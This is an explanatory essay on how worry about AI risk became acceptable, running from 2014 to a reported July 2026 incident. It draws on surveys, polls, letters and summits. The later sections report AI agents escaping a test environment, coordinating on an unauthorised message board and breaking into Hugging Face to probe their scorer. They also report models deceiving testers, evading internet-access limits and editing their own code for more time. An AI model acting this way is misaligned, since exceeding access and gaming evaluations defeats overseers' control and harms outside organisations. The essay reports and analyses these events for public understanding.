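Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue goals that conflict with human survival, and that people might be unable to stop it. Musk recommended the book in August and tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

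These remarks made it somewhat safer for researchers to voice concern. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research on making AI safe and beneficial. Many leading researchers signed, and Musk gave $10 million to fund the research. But the letter was mild enough for almost anyone in the field to sign, since it mentioned "potential pitfalls" and not extinction. The ridicule also continued, with Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, comparing fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

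When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, governments mostly responded by spending more on AI. Within days South Korea announced a fund of about $860 million. In 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". AI Impacts defines a Sputnik moment as an event that makes people change course together, especially because a rival has a technology they lack. An impressive feat can therefore create common knowledge that it is time to act, and people may act by building AI faster.

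OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. People who could not follow a game of Go could judge a conversation for themselves, and by one estimate 100 million people were using the program by the end of January 2023. Google's managers responded by declaring a "code red" and rushing out a competitor. ChatGPT's release also led to the most open worry about AI so far, over the next six months.

### Spring 2023

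On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

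Expressing worry about AI could still draw laughter in 2023. On 30 March, a reporter at the White House quoted Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die unless AI development stopped, and people in the room laughed.

On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who had done much of the early work on neural networks, had left Google. He said he wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected his employer. He had believed that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. His case is an unusually clear example of the difference between being convinced of a danger and feeling free to discuss it, because the new systems changed his mind but he felt free to talk only after resigning.

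On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of the three leading laboratories, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers said people found it hard to voice such concerns, and the statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. Reporters at the White House asked about the statement and received a serious answer.

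The statement was thus a deliberate attempt at a fire alarm, and among researchers and officials it came closer to being one than anything else before July 2026. Like Berg's 1974 letter, it had a date and eminent signatures. But Berg's letter also listed experiments for biologists to postpone, and they did. The 2023 statement contained no specific request, which is probably why people who disagreed about almost everything else could sign it.

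### Politicians: Bletchley and Paris

European leaders took up the warning quickly. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited governments to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. A few days before the summit, he said that people might lose control of AI altogether, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it and that he did not want to be "alarmist". American officials had talked about nuclear war and climate change in much the same way.

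At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States set up institutes to test such models. But the governments did not agree to any limits, or fully agree on which danger mattered. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, said in London that week that when an old man loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, that is existential for him.

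The mood had changed by the time governments met in Paris in February 2025. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety within hours of taking office. His vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". France, the host, promoted investment. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, though Britain complained that the text said too little about security. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

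Elections and rivalry with China explain this better than any new evidence that AI was safe. Two weeks before the summit, about a hundred experts chaired by Bengio had published an international report on the risks of AI, and it was not reassuring. As with climate change, politicians became less willing to be seen worrying even as the evidence accumulated.

The retreat was only partial. California passed a law in September 2025 requiring developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans. In March 2026 Bengio told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon", IBTimes Australia reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Even so, the "doomers" had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek.

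### A book and a harder demand

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if a company builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, with anything like present methods, everyone will die. The book became a bestseller.

On 22 October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. This suggests that worry about AI had not become a mark of party loyalty, as worry about climate change had. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all been willing to sign a 2023 statement warning that AI might cause human extinction, but they did not sign this call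 to ban what they were building.

### What researchers say in private

AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times with nearly identical questions. The latest closed in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures.

| Survey | People who answered | Response rate | Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median chance of extinction or something as bad | Want more priority for AI safety research |
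|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | by 2061 | 5% (for "extremely bad" outcomes) | 49% |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | by 2059 | 5% | 69% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | by 2047 | 5% | 70% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 after checks | 10% | by 2042 | 10% | 72% |

The expected date moved by two years between 2016 and 2022, by twelve in the "eventful fourteen months" that included the release of ChatGPT, and by five more in the next fourteen months. By contrast, most of the rise in support for safety research came before the release of ChatGPT, the event that people most often call an alarm. With only two surveys from 2016 to 2022, nobody can tell whether support rose steadily or suddenly in those years.

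The median estimate of extinction risk did not change between 2022 and 2023, although Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement both came between those surveys. It then doubled, but the doubling exaggerates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when only a few of them change their answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that in 2023 between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of such an outcome, depending on the question. In 2024 the figure for all the questions together was 51 per cent. The average answer to the most general question rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

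That question asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some researchers are instead asked only about the next hundred years, and others about people losing control of AI. In 2023 the version about losing control had a median of 10 per cent, twice that of the general question, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so researchers evidently do not just report precise views they already hold. Wording affects dates even more. In the latest survey, researchers gave an even chance of machines taking over every *occupation* by 2098, 56 years later than for every *task*. The forecast for occupations has also been less stable. According to AI Impacts, it moved nearly five decades earlier between 2022 and 2023, while the forecast for tasks moved 12 years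 earlier.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking about extinction in this way encourages people to take the idea seriously. Another worry is that people who are already alarmed are more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the invitation does not mention risk and that 95 per cent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Researchers who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5 per cent. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people who had chosen to attend a Harvard talk on the subject gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent before it began. If large numbers of such people had answered the survey, its median would probably be much higher.

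The low response rate still leaves room for bias, and the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less. Researchers who consider a risk possible may also worry more about other risks. Portfolio cites another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study of 272 experts, who thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But the study counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than extinction.

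Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should develop. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 34 per cent wanted faster development over the next five years, 34 per cent wanted slower development, and 29 per cent preferred the current pace. The share who wanted much slower development rose from 5 to 9 per cent.

These answers are private, so they do not show what researchers dare say to one another, though publishing them may make researchers more willing to speak openly. Grace writes that people had often claimed nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys make that claim hard to repeat.

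### The public

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said yes was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 per cent in December 2022, 52 per cent in August 2023, 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in June 2025. Public concern therefore jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release and hardly changed over the next two years, while the systems improved greatly. Pew's question covers concerns of every kind, from jobs to privacy, and we cannot tell from the results how much of the rise was due to ChatGPT and how much to the warnings.

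Polls about extinction show a less clear trend. Monmouth University found that the share of Americans worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44 per cent in 2015 to 55 per cent in January 2023, before the letters of that spring. YouGov, asking about the end of the human race with slightly different wording, found 46 per cent concerned in April 2023, 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent that June. Public fear of extinction was therefore no higher in mid-2025 than at the time of the pause letter.

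In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 Americans for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 per cent said somewhat or very likely. Yet 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Americans answered questions about the atomic bomb in much the same way in 1946. Telling a pollster that doom is "somewhat likely" doesn't commit people to doing anything about it. People who follow AI closely seem to have expected the public to care more. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviewed forecasts for 2025 and found that the typical forecaster was about right on technical tests but overestimated public concern.

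| Question | Machine-learning researchers | Politicians | The American public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a datable event? | The statement of 30 May 2023 comes closest | Spring to autumn 2023, with a reversal by February 2025 | No single one; concern jumped between December 2022 and August 2023 |
| Among whom did worry become acceptable? | Much of the field, including the heads of three leading laboratories | British, European and American leaders in 2023, fewer later | Around half of adults |
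| Did people know that others agreed? | Partly, from signatures and published surveys | Yes at Bletchley, from the joint declaration | Unclear, because pollsters seldom ask |
| Did they agree on what to do? | On more safety research, but not on the pace | On testing and further talks, but not on limits | Many supported a pause in polls, but few campaigned for one |
| How much had been done before? | More than a decade of safety research by small groups | Ethical principles and a draft European law | Press coverage since 2014 |

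### The Lemoine effect

In *The Lemoine Effect*, a page on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares offer an explanation for why so many warnings about AI achieved so little. They claim that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others correctly dismiss it because the technology is not yet dangerous. In their account, people then keep dismissing the concern out of habit as the technology improves.

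Yudkowsky and Soares named the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who told the *Washington Post* in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google called the claim unfounded and dismissed him the next month, and many people mocked him. His case fits the early part of the pattern well, because most experts thought he was wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares also think he was wrong.

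The rest of the evidence fits badly, because a strong effect should have made the question of machine consciousness harder to raise. Instead, the philosopher David Chalmers addressed it at a leading machine-learning conference that November, and in 2023 a group of scientists and philosophers published a list of signs for assessing it. Anthropic hired a researcher to work on the welfare of its models in 2024 and announced a research programme the following year. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that companies tell their chatbots not to claim consciousness. But they quote instructions for Anthropic's Claude to treat the question as open, which Google had not done in 2022. Some people still want the subject closed. In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called research on AI welfare premature and dangerous.

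OpenAI's language model GPT-2 is a second test. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. Many researchers thought this was a publicity stunt, and OpenAI released the model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have brought up GPT-2 ever since when a company calls its own model dangerous, the habit Yudkowsky and Soares describe. But concern about AI-generated fake news recovered. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent of researchers said they were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, a higher share than for any other danger in Portfolio's account. People seem to have learned to distrust the companies' warnings without ignoring the problem.

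Yudkowsky and Soares also list incidents that they say the world ignored. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses and obtaining nuclear codes. Later, models from OpenAI and Anthropic deceived the people testing them, and a program from the Japanese company Sakana AI tried to edit its own code to give itself more time. Saying the world ignored these incidents is an exaggeration, since Microsoft restricted the length of Bing's conversations within days. But no government changed course over them. It is plausible that researchers have grown used to such incidents, but this is hard to test because people who have learned not to raise an alarm leave no record of it.

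Hinton does not fit the effect. He was not easily alarmed and raised the alarm late, which is partly why people listened to him.

### Scoring the predictions of 2017

| What Yudkowsky expected | The record to mid-2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No event before AGI will make it common knowledge that action is due | The statement of May 2023 made worry respectable, but without agreement on how close AGI was or what to do | Stands so far |
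| People will disagree openly about how near AGI is until the end | Experts' dates still range over decades | Stands so far |
| Only very late will it be acceptable to say that AGI is 15 or 10 years off | Researchers and executives said so freely from 2023 | Cannot be judged until AGI arrives |
| Sceptics will still be able to say that no AI writes computer science papers or holds a sensible conversation | AI systems do both | Failed |
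| Prestigious heads of research groups will still publish articles deriding worry about extinction | The heads of the three leading laboratories endorsed the worry; some other prominent figures derided it | Mostly failed |
| A Hollywood film will set off any general panic, which will focus on trivial dangers | There was no general panic | Cannot be judged |
| Anyone who proposes a specific alarm will be contradicted by the next person to propose one | Proposals differed, and feats on the lists came and went | Stands so far |

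Yudkowsky's failed prediction about papers and conversations deserves some leniency, because he said he had invented the scenario to make his point concrete. His prediction about Hollywood came close to being tested. President Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI in the summer of 2023, and an aide said it gave him more to worry about before he signed his order on AI safety that October. But by then his officials had already negotiated safety promises from the leading companies.

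Recent forecasts show that people still read the evidence differently. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had predicted progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later, so that year's events did not show who was right. Yudkowsky had said that each advance would leave people about as unsure as before.

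The panellist who had confidently predicted that programs would not reach 80 per cent on Winograd schemas within two years was also right, though only just. Programs reached about 90 per cent a few months after the two years ended, so the same forecast over three years would have been badly wrong.

In 2020 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, proposed "canaries", achievements that would warn people to start worrying. Yudkowsky had said nobody would do this convincingly. The canaries included self-driving cars and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion on the EA Forum, objected that a warning is only useful if enough time remains between these achievements and AGI. Programs had mastered Winograd schemas before Etzioni's article appeared, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities.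 Neither served as an alarm, because nobody had agreed to treat it as one.

Yudkowsky's most important mistake was to underestimate how respectable the worry would become among the heads of research groups. He expected ridicule from the top of the field to hold back everyone else, but by 2023 those closest to building AGI were among the most prominent people warning about it. Taken literally, he predicted only that some heads of research groups would still be deriding the worry, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, did so throughout. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate of the risk as below 0.01 per cent, compared with 10 to 25 per cent for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Yudkowsky also assumed that people held back from acting because they feared looking foolish, but the executives who gave these warnings lost that fear and kept building, each arguing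 that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first.

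## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the response to it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. An agent is an AI program that carries out a multi-step task by itself. The intrusion hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it was a warning shot because AI systems had attacked another company without being asked. It is also the best test so far of whether a warning shot can become a fire alarm moment. OpenAI disclosed its part on a known date, outsiders investigated, and company staff, executives and governments all responded within about ten weeks.

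### A wake-up call about what?

OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July. Two days later Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, called it "a wake up call", according to a BBC story that the Kenyan broadcaster KBC carried. He was talking about computer security, as his company had faced 17,000 attacks in a very short time. He expected such attacks to become common and thought most firms had not noticed that the "game has changed". The British government urged organisations to strengthen their defences, while its AI Security Institute studied how the agents had behaved.

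Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, also urged people to wake up, in his case to the risk of losing control of AI. Dagens PS's *"AI-attack väckarklocka" säger Hugging Face-grundaren*, a Swedish news report, gives his reasons: nobody had directed the agents or intended the attack, it had done real damage, and more powerful agents would soon follow. Soares told reporters that the system in some sense knew its makers did not want this, and that it did not care.

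The people who raised the alarm after the intrusion spoke openly, unlike those in the smoke-filled room, who hid a doubt they shared. But they were describing two different dangers, so a listener could easily have overestimated how much they agreed. Better security would address Wolf's concern, whereas Hobbhahn's implies that developers do not yet know how to build such agents safely.

### What the investigators found

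Two employees of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's offices. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by the Italian company noze, says the investigators concluded that the agents' main goal was to understand how the program that scored their test worked.

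On this account, the agents were trying to get a better test result and had no plan to escape human control for its own sake. That isn't reassuring, because companies train AI systems by scoring them, and the same motive could appear in many other tasks.

The evidence about motives has gaps. noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), a Brazilian news report, says that some of the activity went unrecorded and that the investigators used other AI agents to get through the large number of records. METR later called for deeper independent inquiries into such incidents, partly to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR estimates that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

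One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get. The journalist Eoin Higgins took nearly the opposite view in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026), published on 25 October. He argued that the first reactions were overblown and that commentators had accepted the AI industry's own stories about the power of its products. In his view, OpenAI had simply failed to restrict its agents properly. He cited a widely shared blog post that credited the agents with founding "civilizations", and a congressman who wrote that they had chosen a leader and used "kamikaze agents".

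Others made arguments similar to Higgins's. In August the writer Eryk Salvaggio had warned that people who build and deploy AI systems were using the results to avoid responsibility. On 11 September the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* blamed human decisions for the breach.

Higgins is right that METR's inquiry was narrow. It did not cover how good OpenAI's safeguards were, how far the intrusion went, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. But his claim that the agents coordinated as OpenAI had instructed conflicts with the investigators' description of the message board as unsanctioned. His main point is compatible with Hobbhahn's, because OpenAI could have set up the test badly and the agents could still have done things nobody had asked them to do. A developer's failure to contain its own system is also part of what worries people who fear losing control of AI.

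### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to make slowing down possible, because every company and country is under pressure not to do it alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

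Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter as companies by the next day. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement had given almost the same reason.

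*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a user of the code-sharing site GitHub saved on the first day, has 1,134 signers. Nearly a quarter of them (267) withheld their names, even though some of the most senior people in the industry had signed openly. Speaking up evidently still seemed risky to these anonymous signers, though they may have feared their managers, online abuse or visa trouble more than looking cowardly.

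The total later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison, so about 86 per cent of the eventual signatories had signed by the first evening. Bloomberg had reported on the letter while it was still circulating, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Collecting signatures before publication avoids the hardest part of a threshold cascade, because nobody has to be the first to speak out publicly.

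Not everyone in the industry agreed. In a later post, *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz observes that opponents of the letter wanted AI to go fast but imagined slower progress than its supporters expected. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about how quickly AI would improve, which the intrusion could not settle.

### Companies stop their own training

No leading laboratory paused in response to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its newest models. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that the pause lasted just over two weeks and came amid alarming cases of OpenAI's agents behaving in unintended ways. According to the same report, OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it added new safeguards.

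On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. On 31 August, it announced in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused some riskier forms of training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access on the 20th. The company stopped that run, then suspended other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. At the end of the month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*,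 reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

These pauses are better evidence of serious worry than signatures, because each one delayed a company that was racing its competitors. The pauses were also partial, and each company stopped because of faults in its own systems. No company is known to have paused because of what happened at another.

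### Amodei's essay and the replies

By early September some senior people wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *Pacing consensus*, a blog post of 6 September, Sloan (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no laboratory could responsibly continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and his hope that voluntary slowdowns would become common. In the following days Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of putting competition before safety.

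Amodei published his own call, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September. He gives two reasons for it. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second is the Hugging Face intrusion. He concedes that the intrusion is easy to dismiss, but argues that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned with what people want, could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that such a group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He asks every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

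Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
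3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Amodei also explains why he had not supported a pause earlier. He writes that it made "little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had signed the extinction statement that year, so he was not waiting for worry to become socially acceptable. By his own account, he changed his mind because the evidence had changed, which is how Grace expects people to respond.

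His rivals answered within days. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported independent auditors but did not want a handful of companies to control the technology. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, suggesting on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together and mentioning that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security, as ETV Bharat reported.

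They gave up little by agreeing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Musk also sells computing capacity to Anthropic. Altman told Fortune on the day of the essay that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public that year because of safety concerns. But according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, OpenAI's finance chief had already told staff that the company could go public as early as 2027, so it is not clear that Altman gave anything up.

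Critics mostly questioned Amodei's motives, and the investor David Sacks did so publicly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the companies regulate themselves, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Szilard's colleagues had similarly suspected him of wanting money from his patent. An executive who warned about AI in 2026 was more likely to be accused of marketing than of cowardice, and an incident that makes fear respectable does not remove that suspicion.

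### Washington's answer

President Trump rejected the idea at once. By 14 September he had said that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, according to Axios. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes his reason, "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development of AI. The United States and the Soviet Union were similarly suspicious of each other's plans for controlling the atomic bomb in 1946.

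Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to ensure that any problems are fixed.

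IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the controls should also prevent models from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways". That clause is very probably a response to the summer's break-ins. But the accord is unenforceable and sets no limit on the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign.

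That same month the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This comes closer to a shared response between governments than the accord does, because each country needs to hear about a warning shot in the other before it can respond.

### October to early December

People at Hugging Face were calmer than many outsiders. On 4 November its chief executive, Clément Delangue, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI "close to zero", Exame reported, and argued that open models, which anyone can download and adapt, were part of the answer to the industry's risks. Wolf told a conference in Helsinki that month that the attackers had stolen no critical data. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report, he said the safety limits of closed models had stopped his staff from using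 them to analyse the attack, so they had used an open one. The company's business is sharing open models, so both men had reason to emphasise their benefits. In mid-November t3n's *Agentische KI* (2026), a German article, still raised the question of whether the hack was the result of mere sloppiness or a new kind of threat.

Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he outlines a possible law. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

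Evaluators did not get everything he had promised in September. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes in early December that the companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them fully employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Mowshowitz thinks the commitment "has not entirely survived contact with reality".

### How much the intrusion caused

Calls to slow down had begun before July. On 4 June Anthropic published a report, *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI might be able to design its own successors within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes it as a call for laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause, and notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares a few days earlier. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, Amodei compared political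 institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to say hello. That month the US government ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to restrict access to its models, then lifted the order several weeks later.

In September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra after giving it the highest danger rating for hacking under its own rules. The Algorithmic Bridge credits Coxon's resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream, and suggests that a reported AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, was further evidence of AI's rapid progress.

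The intrusion influenced some responses more than others. It was clearly one cause of OpenAI's pause in August. Amodei names it as one of his two reasons, and the accord has a clause on hacking. It had the least influence on the employees' letter, which doesn't mention the intrusion and is based on the automation of AI research. The letter was published only a week after the disclosure, so the organisers had probably begun before they knew of the intrusion, though the news may have persuaded some people to sign.

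The intrusion's effect on public opinion is harder to establish. Pew and YouGov polled in June 2025, 13 months before the intrusion. If people answered the same questions differently in late 2026, anything that happened in between could have caused the change, including a bestselling book and several generations of new models. To isolate the intrusion's effect, a pollster would have to ask the same question shortly before 21 July and again shortly after, ideally before Coxon resigned. Alarmed headlines can't show that the intrusion changed public opinion, since concern had been high since 2023.

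| Question | Company staff | Executives | Governments | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a datable event? | The letter of 28 July | Amodei's essay of 12 September | The accord of 29 September comes closest | The disclosure of 21 July was news, but its effect is unknown |
| Among whom did worry become acceptable? | More than 1,300 signers, though many stayed anonymous | The heads of most leading laboratories, who had mostly voiced worry before | Britain already took the risk seriously; the White House accepted safeguards but not a slowdown | Around half of Americans were already concerned |
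| Did people know that others agreed? | Yes, from the signatures | Yes, from public replies | Partly, from the accord and talks with China | Unclear |
| Did they agree on what to do? | On developing the means to slow down | Largely on outside evaluators, but not on limits | On voluntary controls at most | Unclear |
| How much had been done before? | Earlier letters and years of safety research | Company safety policies and Anthropic's report of June | Testing institutes, some laws and the June order to Anthropic | Years of press coverage |

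The intrusion by itself was therefore not a fire alarm moment. The letter came close to being one for company staff, and the essay came close for executives. Executives had been free to worry since 2023, but now they also said publicly that the industry should slow down.

### What these months add to the predictions of 2017

Yudkowsky predicted that people would always be able to argue about the signs. Four months after the intrusion, informed people still disagreed about whether it showed that AI was slipping out of control or that OpenAI had run a careless test.

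His prediction that no event before AGI would make it common knowledge that action was due still holds, but less clearly than before. In September 2026 the heads of rival companies publicly agreed within two days that development should slow, which they had not done together in 2023. They did not agree on how much or on who would enforce it, and the American president refused. The forecast that prestigious research heads would keep deriding the worry looks even weaker. Less than a year after LeCun gave up his post at Meta, the company's chief scientist signed the employees' letter.

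The order of events resembles Grace's example of a room with a faint smell of burning. Employees spoke first, then a chief scientist, then one chief executive, then his rivals, and each statement made the next one easier. Amodei's essay came seven and a half weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, which is quick compared with the responses to ozone depletion or climate change, but slow given his estimate that agents might be able to take over the internet in as little as six months.

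Yudkowsky's "law of continued failure" is that institutions which mishandle early signs will mishandle later ones. It was tested in September, when another OpenAI agent got past restrictions only two months after the first intrusion. OpenAI had evidently not solved the problem, but it stopped the training run, suspended related work and gave up a planned release, which is more than it had done about any earlier warning.

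## What the cases share and where they differ

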